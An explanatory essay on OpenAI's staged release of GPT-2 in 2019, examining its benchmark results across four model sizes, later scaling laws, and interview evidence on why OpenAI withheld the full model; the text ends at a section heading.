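# GPT-2's staged release and the spread of belief in scale

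## GPT-2, its staged release and the question

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced on 14 February 2019. It could continue the opening lines of a news story or a piece of fiction for about a page in fluent English. OpenAI released a small version immediately but withheld the full version for nine months, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. GPT-2 was similar in design to an earlier OpenAI model but more than ten times larger. Many researchers, companies and investors have since come to think that making language models larger is the main way to make them more capable. GPT-2 contributed to that change of mind, but it is hard to say how much of its influence came from the model itself and how much from OpenAI's public warning about it.

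### The model

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. (In practice it works with fragments of words as well as whole ones.) Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

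Each factor on the right is the probability of one word given everything that precedes it. To train the program, developers run real text through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The program can then write by picking one of the likely next words, adding it to the text, and repeating. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Their trained values are the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

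Radford and colleagues argued that predicting words is a broad skill, because ordinary web pages are full of tasks that somebody has already done. A page may quote a French sentence and then give the English, so a program has to learn a little translation to predict such pages well. The researchers therefore tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. For example, to get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of the article and let the model continue.

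GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from some eight million web pages, collected by following links in posts on the forum Reddit that other users had voted up. The model is a Transformer, the same type of neural network as OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, and Radford and colleagues changed little in the design. They moved some components, enlarged the vocabulary, and doubled the length of text the model could take into account, from 512 word fragments to 1,024. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's public announcement, called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and data.

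OpenAI trained four models on this plan, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The smallest was the same size as the original GPT, and the name GPT-2 at first meant only the largest. Training a copy of the largest was expensive but feasible. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and people who rebuilt the model, puts the computing cost at 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class at around 20 dollars.

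### What OpenAI published and what it held back

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published the technical paper, the smallest of the four models and the code for generating text with it. It held back the weights of the three larger models, the training data and the training code. The announcement listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other groups would be able to reproduce the work, but hoped to limit their number at first and give researchers time to discuss what such models might do. Its staff later described other motives in interviews.

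The basic method was fully public, but outsiders did not have the finished model. The paper explained how large the models were, how they differed from the first GPT and where the training text came from.

In May 2019 OpenAI named its policy "staged release". It would publish a family of models over time, from smallest to largest, and review the effects after each step. Meanwhile, it shared the two largest models with selected partners for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the following timeline.

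| Date (2019) | Model released | Name in early documents | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 117M | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345M | Sample outputs of all four models, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 762M | First version of OpenAI's report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5B | Updated report, a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

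The two sets of names refer to the same models. OpenAI miscounted the parameters and later corrected the figures, so papers and news stories from 2019 often use the lower numbers.

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores to mean that the full model would add little risk beyond what was already public. Other groups had also released larger language models since August. Finally, OpenAI wanted to complete the staged release so that later developers could learn from a full example.

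OpenAI's staff had also looked for signs of misuse on public forums where people had earlier organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues report that they found some talk of misusing GPT-2, a few explicit plans, and no clear sharing of malicious code. They summed this up as "minimal evidence of planned misuse". Some other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for several ideologies after further training on extremist writing. OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI judged it too unreliable to use alone.

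The finding of minimal misuse is also weaker evidence about the full model than it sounds, because for most of the nine months very few people outside OpenAI and its partners had access to a model of that quality. Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2, and they acknowledge that state agencies and other skilled groups are hard to observe.

### Belief in scale

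A model's scale is the number of its parameters and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Belief in scale is the view that increasing these, with few new ideas, will keep producing large gains in capability. It combines a claim that size produced the gains so far with a forecast that more size will produce more of them. Someone can accept the claim and reject the forecast, for example by crediting GPT-2's fluency to its size while expecting very little from the next tenfold increase.

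Belief in scale also differs from fear of the models. Someone who read the news about GPT-2 might have been convinced that it was dangerous without having any opinion about where its abilities came from.

OpenAI stated a cautious version of the belief in February 2019. It reasoned that tasks such as answering questions and translating are parts of predicting text in general, so it hypothesised that performance on them would improve further with more computing power and data. It added that others had published similar hypotheses. Radford and colleagues cited earlier work, including a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues of how the performance of several kinds of model changes with model size and training data size. The idea was therefore in print before GPT-2 existed, so the question is how it spread.

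### Two explanations

On one account, people came to believe in scale because of the model itself. The evidence was its scores on standard tests and samples of its writing. The scores bear directly on scale, because Radford and colleagues tested the same design at four sizes and reported that results generally improved with size. Anyone who reads English can judge the samples without knowing the tests, but a striking page of prose does not by itself show that size produced it. The samples also made the model look somewhat better than it was, because OpenAI chose them by hand. OpenAI said that a good sample usually took a few tries, and put the success rate at about half for subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit.

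The rival account gives the main credit to the warning, meaning OpenAI's public statement that it was withholding the full model because of possible misuse. The general argument is older than GPT-2. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways in which spreading true information can lead to harm. One is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk even when the idea is already public. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm has countless options and must work out which are worth the trouble. If the defenders talk mainly about viral weapons, they have done part of that work for him. Trying to conceal something can make matters worse, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the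 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-2 if we replace the adversary with a laboratory director or a graduate student. They must also search, in their case among research directions that might be worth years of work, and OpenAI had just announced that one of those directions led to something too risky to publish in the usual way. The mechanism would be the same whether or not it was harmful for more people to take that direction.

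Bostrom's catalogue also covers the other explanation. He defines an idea hazard as a general idea that creates risk even without a detailed specification, and notes that merely showing something can be done, as with the nuclear bomb, may encourage others to attempt it. If GPT-2's scores and samples convinced people, they were a demonstration of this kind.

One small case from the episode fits attention hazard in Bostrom's original sense. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had caused the talk of misuse they found on public forums, and they noted that this talk had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of the technology and did not build anything. The publicity therefore seems to have reached them without teaching them much, although this rests on the judgment of Solaiman and colleagues rather than on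 a measurement.

The argument that the warning spread belief in scale requires that the people it drew to GPT-2 also learned that size had produced the model's ability. This is the argument's weak point, because people could easily hear about the model without learning that. A person who heard only that a company had built a program too dangerous to release might conclude that the program was dangerous, that the company had a secret technique, or that it wanted publicity. Shevlane observes that a laboratory can hardly claim that its work is risky without also seeming to claim a breakthrough, because a new and powerful ability is grounds for both, and that many researchers heard OpenAI's warning as a bid for scientific credit. People who disbelieved the claim had a reason to discount GPT-2 altogether, while those who believed it might well have looked for a clever new idea rather than crediting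 the model's size.

Still, the form of this warning made the right lesson about scale easier to find. OpenAI published the small model and held back the larger ones because, as Solaiman and colleagues explain, performance tends to improve with size. Anyone who compared the version judged safe to publish with those held back would have found that they differed in number of parameters and very little else. At least one member of the public drew the lesson, or the half of it that concerns the past, in the first discussions. On the evening of 14 February, the MetaFilter user latkes (2019) posted the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, and a commenter found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea", only a relatively simple network. The post quoted both the results and the warning, so we cannot tell which of them prompted the comment.

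The same difficulty affects all the evidence, because OpenAI put the samples, the scores, the warning and its own hypothesis about scale on a single web page. Both explanations can also be true of one person, who may have read the samples because of the warning and found them convincing. Suppose OpenAI had published the same paper and samples, released all four models on the same day, and made no special mention of danger. The warning mattered to the extent that fewer people would then have come to believe in scale, or would have done so later. Now suppose OpenAI had issued the same warning about a model that wrote no better than its predecessors. Any belief that would have been missing in that case can be attributed to the model.

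Withholding the weights was a further factor, separate from the statement that explained it. It kept most researchers from trying the full model themselves, which may have slowed the spread of belief in scale. By November, the staged release had also made public four models that differed in size but hardly at all in design, so anyone with a suitable computer could compare them.

### What each explanation predicts

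Neither of those imagined histories happened, so the evidence has to come from points on which the explanations' predictions differ.

Press reports are one kind of evidence about whether the warning or the model did more to convince people that scale mattered. If it was mostly the warning, reports should give prominence to the decision to withhold GPT-2, and a fair number should also mention that it was an existing design made larger. If they stressed the danger but left out the size, the warning would have drawn attention without spreading belief in scale, at least through newspapers. If it was mostly the model, press coverage matters less. The people who changed their minds should mostly be those who read the paper or tried the released versions, and the useful articles would be those that printed samples. Even here the two accounts overlap, since an editor may have printed the samples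 only because the warning had made them news.

Copying is harder to interpret because both explanations predict it, so counting copies cannot distinguish between them. The copiers' reasons and targets are more informative. People attracted by the warning should talk about the secrecy or the danger, aim to match the withheld model, and lose interest once OpenAI had released it. People convinced by the results should talk about those results and want to build something larger than GPT-2, since belief in scale is a belief about what larger models will do. Shevlane interviewed one student, Connor Leahy, who said that the mystique around GPT-2 was part of what had attracted him to rebuilding it. But there was also a practical motive that supports neither explanation. Researchers who wanted to study or use the full model but were not OpenAI's partners had to train one themselves. Such copies resulted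 from the withholding, and people would have made them even if OpenAI had never mentioned misuse.

The explanations differ most in what they predict about models announced without a warning. If the warning mattered most, such models should have attracted less notice than GPT-2 and changed fewer minds, even when they were as large and capable. If the model mattered most, a more capable model should have persuaded more people than GPT-2 did, whatever its makers said about danger. That prediction depends on which capability one compares. Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, was clearly weaker than GPT-2 at generating text, as Shevlane points out, but GPT-2 had little or no advantage over it on tasks such as classifying or searching text. General readers would see little of interest in a model that cannot write a fluent paragraph, so both explanations predict that the public would ignore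 it. A better test would be a model that wrote at least as well as GPT-2 and whose makers published it without a warning.

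## Experiments: what GPT-2's results showed about size

People who studied GPT-2's results in February 2019 could have come to believe in scale even if OpenAI had given no warning about the model, provided the results were good evidence for it. How strong that evidence looked depended on which document they read. The table of scores in OpenAI's announcement compared the full model with previous records and human scores, but left out the three smaller models. Someone who read only the announcement learned that GPT-2 was a bigger GPT and that it did well, but could not see how much the extra size had helped. Radford and colleagues reported results for all four models in the technical paper, which let readers make that comparison.

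### Four sizes of one design

Isolating the effect of size requires changing a model's size and keeping everything else the same, and Radford and colleagues came fairly close to this. They trained all four models on the same web pages with the same objective, and each model was two to three times as large as the one before. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each model, so that no model was held back by a setting that suited another size. Testing the models zero-shot also helped, because if they had first been trained on examples of each task, the scores would have depended partly on that training.

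The four models differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the gains. The larger models had more layers and wider ones, so the gains might have come from depth rather than from the number of parameters. Larger models also need more computation for every word of training, so computation rose along with parameters. All four models were trained on the same data, so the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of using more data.

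Comparisons with earlier records are harder to interpret, because other researchers had set those records with different data and designs. The smallest model helps separate out the effect of size, since it was no larger than the original GPT. The paper's main table has ten measures of how well the models predict text. The smallest model beat the previous record on four of them, the second on five, the third on eight and the full model on nine. Roughly four of the full model's nine records can therefore be credited to GPT-2's training text and methods rather than its size.

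### Where size helped

Four of the ten measures show the range of results. Two are accuracies and two are perplexities. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test | 124M | 355M | 774M | 1.5B | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
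| LAMBADA, accuracy | 45.99% | 55.48% | 60.12% | 63.24% | 59.23% |
| Children's Book Test (common nouns), accuracy | 87.65% | 92.35% | 93.45% | 93.30% | 85.7% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 | 18.3 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 | 21.8 |

LAMBADA asks the model to supply the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read a good deal of what comes before it. People get more than 95 per cent right. GPT-2 often gave a word that could continue the sentence but not end it, and when the researchers ruled out very common words as answers, the full model's accuracy rose from 52.66 to 63.24 per cent. Larger models were more accurate, but the gains shrank. Each doubling of the parameters added about six points between the two smallest models, four between the middle two and three between the two largest.

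The effect of the last doubling in size varied widely across the other tests. The doubling cut perplexity by 21 per cent on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but by only 5 per cent on One Billion Word, whose shuffled sentences remove any benefit from long context. On common nouns in the Children's Book Test, the full model did slightly worse than the model half its size.

Memorising the tests explains very little of the gain from size. A larger model can store more of its training text, including any test passages that were on the web. To check for this, Radford and colleagues searched the training data for strings of eight word fragments from the tests. On average, 3.2 per cent of these strings appeared there, compared with 5.9 per cent in the tests' own official training sets. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered the full model's accuracy only from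 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.

### Where the largest model was still poor

Predicting text well is, by itself, of little use to most people. Radford and colleagues also tested the models on tasks that people might want done, and the full GPT-2 did poorly on most of them.

The paper's clearest figures on the effect of size come from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. The smallest model did no better than a simple program that gets 1 per cent right by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The full model got 4.1 per cent right, 5.3 times as many as the smallest. Systems that searched documents for answers got 30 to 50 per cent. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, took the test under the same conditions as GPT-2 and scored 17 out of 100, with three of those answers marked generously. The probability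 GPT-2 gave to its own answers was some guide to whether they were correct. On the 1 per cent of questions where that probability was highest, it was right 63 per cent of the time.

GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension. On CoQA, a test made of conversations about a document, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people. It matched or beat three of four reference systems that had learned from more than 127,000 worked examples, without training on any of them. Some of its answers came from crude tricks, such as replying to any "who" question with a name from the document.

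GPT-2 summarized news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* poorly. It averaged 21.4 on the standard measure, which counts words and phrases shared with a human summary. Picking three sentences at random from the article scored 21.0, and taking the first three scored 31.6. GPT-2's score fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:" at the end of the article, so the model had learned that "TL;DR:" signals a summary.

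GPT-2 scored 5 on the usual 100-point scale when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary that an earlier program had compiled. It scored 11.5 from French into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. The researchers were surprised that it did even this well, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data. A later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in it, about 1/500 of what systems that learned without translated examples normally used.

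On the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent and beat the record by seven points. People score above 92 per cent. The test has only 273 questions, so the gain amounts to about 19 questions, and Radford and colleagues advised caution about the result.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, described the model's zero-shot performance as "still far from use-able" in practice, so readers who judged the model by its scores had good reason to be unimpressed. Belief in scale depends instead on how much performance improves with size, which the paper charted for reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering. Its abstract called the improvement "log-linear", meaning that each multiplication of the model's size by the same factor adds roughly the same amount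 to the score. Later, the paper made the weaker claim that the results were "much noisier across tasks" than earlier work on the subject but suggested a similar trend. Some excitement about these results was also reasonable, but many researchers concluded that GPT-2 was only a larger version of known work.

### The remark about underfitting

The nearest thing to a forecast in the paper is a technical remark that all four models "still underfit WebText", the training data. A model underfits when it has not yet captured the patterns in its training text, and overfits when it has learned the peculiarities of that text and does much better on it than on anything new. Radford and colleagues found that their models did about equally well on the training text and on pages held back from training, and that both scores improved as the models got larger. The scores on held-back pages were also still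 improving when training stopped.

To a specialist, this meant that the full GPT-2 could still learn more from the same web pages. OpenAI could expect a better model if it made GPT-2 larger or trained it for longer, and neither required a new idea. This is a good argument that the next increase would improve the model, but it can't be used to predict how many further increases would.

The remark also slightly weakens the comparison by size. If none of the four models had finished improving, their scores depend on how far each had progressed in training as well as on its size.

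### The unicorns

Most readers saw GPT-2's writing, while few read about underfitting. The best-known sample is a news story about unicorns. The researchers' two-sentence prompt described a scientist finding a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes and discovering that they spoke perfect English. GPT-2's continuation ran to nine paragraphs. It named the animals Ovid's Unicorn, gave them four horns, and quoted an invented Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz several times, keeping him in character to the end.

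Radford and colleagues labelled the story as the best of ten attempts, and said that prompts as unusual as this one generally produced worse text. For the question about scale, this selection matters less than the lack of a comparison, because the paper doesn't show the smallest model attempting the same story.

The samples that allow a comparison between model sizes are in the paper's appendix and are much duller. The researchers took five pages from their held-back data and printed what the smallest and largest models wrote next, without choosing among the results. One page is about soldiers in the American Civil War and breaks off as a deserter named Collins goes on trial. In the smallest model's continuation, Collins is discharged, goes to engineering school and then returns home to England. After two paragraphs the article ends and a Reuters report about Syria begins. In the largest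 model's continuation, Collins is sentenced to be shot but stays on active duty, and the text moves on, in the style of the original, to another soldier, born "in Virginia in 1829 during the Revolution". On a page about Muslim Spain, the smallest model's text introduces an emperor of Naples and a King Alfred II of Sweden, while the largest model's text stays with the Christian reconquest but gets many of its dates and battles wrong.

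Size clearly improved the writing. The full model stays on topic and imitates the form of a page far better than a smaller one, though its facts are hardly more reliable. Readers could have seen this difference on the first day at the back of a technical paper.

### Tests on readers and detectors

The staged release made it easier to compare the different model sizes, and trying the models took little skill. According to OpenAI's August update, Adam King launched TalkToTransformer in May 2019, a website where anyone could play with the newly released models.

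OpenAI and its partners also compared the models. In the credibility study, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain used 300 news stories from each of three models. All the stories continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, and no person chose among the stories. About 200 people per model read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The other comparison used a simple detector that classified text as GPT-2's or human by the frequency of words and pairs of words. Clark, Radford and Wu published its accuracy for all four models, on a test where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

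| Measure | 124M | 355M | 774M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility to readers, out of 10 | not tested | 6.07 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| Detector accuracy, model free to pick any word | 88.3% | 88.9% | 77.2% | 74.3% |
| Detector accuracy, model limited to its 40 likeliest words | 96.8% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 92.7% |

People found the larger models' text more credible, and the detector had more trouble identifying it. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it predicted that detection would become harder still as models grew. But the gains from size were uneven. When the models could choose any word, the detector did no worse on the 355-million-parameter model than on the smallest, but its score fell by almost 12 points at the next size.

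In both comparisons, the gain from the second-largest model to the largest was small. The difference in credibility was not statistically significant, although the full model received 19 perfect ratings against 14. The readers were part of the reason. Solaiman and colleagues report that accuracy varied more with model size than clarity or believability did, and that people tended to explain away mistakes when a story seemed plausible. However, one reader of a story by the 355-million-parameter model objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. The study therefore understates how much size improved the text, at least for a reader who checks facts. It also used only one opening sentence.

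The small improvement from the third model to the full one could have suggested that increasing size was starting to help less. But it could also have been small because the increase in size was small. The full model is only twice the size of the third, whereas it is twelve times the size of the smallest. Nobody could tell from the four models alone which explanation was right.

### From four points to a formula

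GPT-2 was tested at four sizes, and many curves pass close to four points. Some keep falling at the same rate, and others level off just beyond the last point. The results also came from one family of models trained on one dataset, and the gains varied by test. They were good evidence that size had helped up to 1.5 billion parameters, but they could not establish how much a model of 15 or 150 billion would gain.

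Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied what was missing. They worked mainly at OpenAI, several of them had worked on GPT-2, and they published in January 2020, eleven months after the announcement and two months after the full model became public. They trained a large number of Transformers on an enlarged version of GPT-2's data, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each model's loss. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. When data and training time were not the limit, the loss followed a simple formula:

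L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

N is the number of parameters excluding the embeddings, which are the tables that turn word fragments and their positions into numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left these out because the trend is much cleaner without them. For models like GPT-2, N is about 12 × layers × width², where width is how many numbers represent each word fragment as it passes through the layers.

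The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the largest has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The formula for N gives

- smallest: 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million
- largest: 12 × 48 × 1,600² ≈ 1.47 billion

so the largest is about 17 times the size of the smallest by this count. The predicted losses are 2.87 and 2.31, a fall of 19.5 per cent. In terms of perplexity, the model goes from being as unsure as if it had about 18 equally likely fragments to choose from to being as unsure as if it had 10. For the step from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion, the formula predicts a fall of only about 5 per cent. A small last step is what one should expect if the trend is continuing normally, and it was no sign that size had stopped helping.

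The GPT-2 paper's perplexity figures allow a rough check, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. From the smallest model to the largest, loss fell by 21 per cent on WikiText-103 and 13 per cent on One Billion Word, with the four other collections of ordinary text in between. Loss fell more on LAMBADA, by 39 per cent, presumably because its makers chose words that are easier to predict with an understanding of the whole passage. The pattern was therefore present in the 2019 results, but only someone who already had the formula would have seen it.

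Kaplan and colleagues also found that a Transformer's shape, including its depth, hardly matters once its size is fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. The type of network does matter, though. LSTMs, an older type, predicted the first words of a text as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later words because they made less use of the earlier ones. This qualifies the view that few new ideas are needed, since the Transformer was itself a fairly new idea.

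The formula supports belief in scale, but it also predicts that large increases in size bring small gains. Doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any additional computing power to increase size, so that with ten times the power they would build a model about five times larger and train it on only about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3, though later work recommended using a greater share of the additional power for data.

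Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the formula held. They knew it must fail eventually, since language is never perfectly predictable, and their own equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, though they guessed that smooth progress in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

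## Records and interviews: why OpenAI withheld the model

The evidence about size was in GPT-2's technical paper. Much of OpenAI's announcement for a wider public was about possible misuse and the decision to withhold the model. OpenAI's reasons for that decision affect how we should judge the warning. If its staff meant to advertise large models, readers who came away impressed by size had understood the intended message. If they had another purpose, any belief in scale that the warning spread was a side effect, as in Bostrom's attention hazard.

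### The people and the witnesses

The announcement lists seven authors. Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu are also listed first on the technical paper. Dario Amodei led the development of the model, according to his website, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Jack Clark ran the policy team, which studied the social effects of AI and how to govern it, and Miles Brundage also worked on policy. The seventh author was Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. After signing the warning, she, Dario and Clark helped found Anthropic, which has built much larger language models and is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

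Eleven other people commented on drafts. A few were OpenAI colleagues, and one, Sam Bowman, was a university language researcher. Several others specialized in law or AI policy, including Rebecca Crootof, Ryan Calo and Allan Dafoe. OpenAI evidently prepared the text as a policy statement as well as a report of results.

The fullest account of the discussions inside OpenAI comes from Shevlane, who held 42 interviews, most about an hour long, with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. Most interviewees appear under pseudonyms. The two most important here are "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI who described how the decision was made, and "Robin", who worked on the policy team.

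Interviews like these can show that an insider gave a certain reason, and readers can check some of the details against dated documents, but not how much each reason mattered or who made the final decision. Shevlane did not have unrestricted access to OpenAI and chose not to study its internal politics. Cameron was speaking at least partly in 2020, after a year of public argument about the decision, when it would have been natural to remember the better reasons more clearly. Someone who works on policy may also not know what the people raising money were thinking.

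The pseudonyms also make it hard to tell whether two accounts are independent. Cameron, for example, may have also spoken publicly under a real name, so a named participant who agrees with Cameron may be the same person.

### From a report on misuse to a worrying model

Before they had GPT-2, OpenAI's staff were already thinking about holding back research. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found is from 2016, when the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow wrote that people worried too much about machines with harmful goals of their own and too little about people who would use machines to do harm. In February 2018, Brundage and many co-authors, including Clark and Dario Amodei, published the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that AI researchers share their code freely and that others often reproduce a new method within days or weeks.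 They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, but left the question open and warned that limiting the spread of a discovery would probably be difficult.

Soon afterwards OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of its principles, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making that argument in public at the time. OpenAI had therefore committed itself to the principle most of a year before it announced GPT-2. That makes it unlikely that anyone invented the principle to promote the model, though it also means that some of the staff were looking for a suitable case. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that acting on publication norms was harder than talking about them.

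OpenAI developed GPT-2 during 2018, and people throughout the company tried it. Cameron said that OpenAI made almost all its release decisions this way, by having many colleagues test a new system and discuss what they found. Staff called the model deepfakes for text, after the faked videos then in the news, and asked whether they should worry about it. The comparison was an obvious one, since GPT-2 wrote fluent stories about things that had never happened. Some people told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections in November 2018. Another interviewee from OpenAI recalled the political background, above all the misinformation on Facebook around the elections of 2016 and 2018.

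The worry grew as training continued and the text improved. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron sent the results to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and thought these samples "got people to freak out a lot more". The announcement gives this story some support, because Brexit and Miley Cyrus were the first two examples OpenAI gave of subjects the model handled well.

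The staff had read samples, compared them with what earlier programs could write, and imagined how a propagandist might use the improvement, but they had not done a study of the risk. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, one of Cameron's colleagues on the policy team pointed out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models, which alarmed Cameron.

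The episode provides a small piece of evidence on how people came to believe in GPT-2's abilities. The samples impressed people inside OpenAI before any public warning could influence them. Cameron described the model as "a very significant qualitative advance" on earlier work. But these were employees of the laboratory that had built it. They knew it was a larger GPT, yet Cameron remembered them discussing fake news rather than size.

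### A symbolic break with open publication

Concern about misuse was only part of the case for withholding the model. Researchers usually published the paper, code and weights together, and few thought of this as a choice. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was "also a symbolic thing", and that much of the thinking came from a wish to take a stand by departing from the usual practice. Robin agreed that there was "some symbolism".

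Cameron argued that laboratories should start practising caution early, because AI was improving quickly and would improve faster, while a research community takes years to change its habits. If laboratories waited until a model was plainly dangerous, they would have no settled way of handling it. Caution about a model like GPT-2 would "seem like a big joke" to many people, but starting then would mean the habits existed in five years' time, when they mattered.

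Someone who accepted this reasoning could have thought the risk of misuse quite small and still have favoured withholding GPT-2 as practice. Critics who showed that GPT-2's text was too unreliable to help a propagandist were therefore answering only half of OpenAI's case. This was partly excusable because the announcement put the possible misuses first, but it also included the other half. OpenAI described GPT-2 as perhaps the "early beginnings" of a concern that would grow. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long debated what to publish, and hoped that its own experiment would serve as a case study for AI.

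OpenAI also had few other ways to limit misuse. It released the small model under a standard open licence and added a request that users act responsibly and say when GPT-2 had written a text. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce the request. Robin said that OpenAI had considered using licences against misuse, but that nobody can enforce them everywhere, least of all against an authoritarian government. Once the weights were public, OpenAI would have no practical control over how people used them.

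### Transformer-XL

On 29 January 2019, sixteen days before OpenAI's announcement, two Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a version of the Transformer network that could take account of much longer stretches of text. Their list of exciting applications included "generating realistic, long articles".

The post dismayed Cameron and others at OpenAI. It showed that Google was close to the same ability, and they expected Google to publish as normal and say little about the dangers. Cameron summed up their response as "We should try and frame this." Shevlane explains that being first mattered because withholding GPT-2 would achieve nothing once somebody else had released a model that wrote equally well, and because whoever spoke first would have the best chance of setting the topic of public discussion.

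If Cameron was right that colleagues were already advising against a release before the midterms, OpenAI cannot have got the idea of withholding the model from the Google post. The post may help explain why OpenAI made its announcement when it did and why it displayed the warning so prominently. The post's date and wording fit Cameron's account, but only his recollection connects the post to the decision.

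The wish to frame the subject also complicates OpenAI's account of itself. A laboratory that only wanted to keep a tool away from propagandists could have said nothing, or published a paper without the striking samples. OpenAI's policy staff wanted people to notice the ability to generate text and to see it as a risk from the start. In Bostrom's terms, they accepted an attention hazard, partly because they believed the attention was coming anyway.

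### Why the model was so large

The interviews explain why OpenAI withheld a large model, but not why it had built one. According to Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, the company built it because Dario Amodei wanted a language model that could learn from human feedback.

Amodei helped invent that method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of a program's outputs. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the first program to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. The method was meant to help with safety, since it lets people show a machine what they want when they cannot write it down as a rule. Applying it to language requires a model whose text is good enough to judge, because if both answers were gibberish, people's preferences between them would carry little information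 about what they value.

OpenAI's later work fits this account. In September 2019 its researchers, including Amodei, published experiments in which they trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human preferences. These experiments do not prove that feedback was the original purpose, because researchers often find new uses for existing models. We also cannot infer what Radford or Sutskever wanted from one leader's aim. Radford had good scientific reasons of his own to try a bigger model, since the first GPT had worked well.

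Amodei's plan made sense only if a larger model would write noticeably better, which is a modest form of the belief in scale. At least one of the project's leaders was therefore acting on some version of that belief before GPT-2 existed. The plan also shows that OpenAI's staff could have different reasons for making the model large and for warning people about it.

### The charge of a publicity stunt

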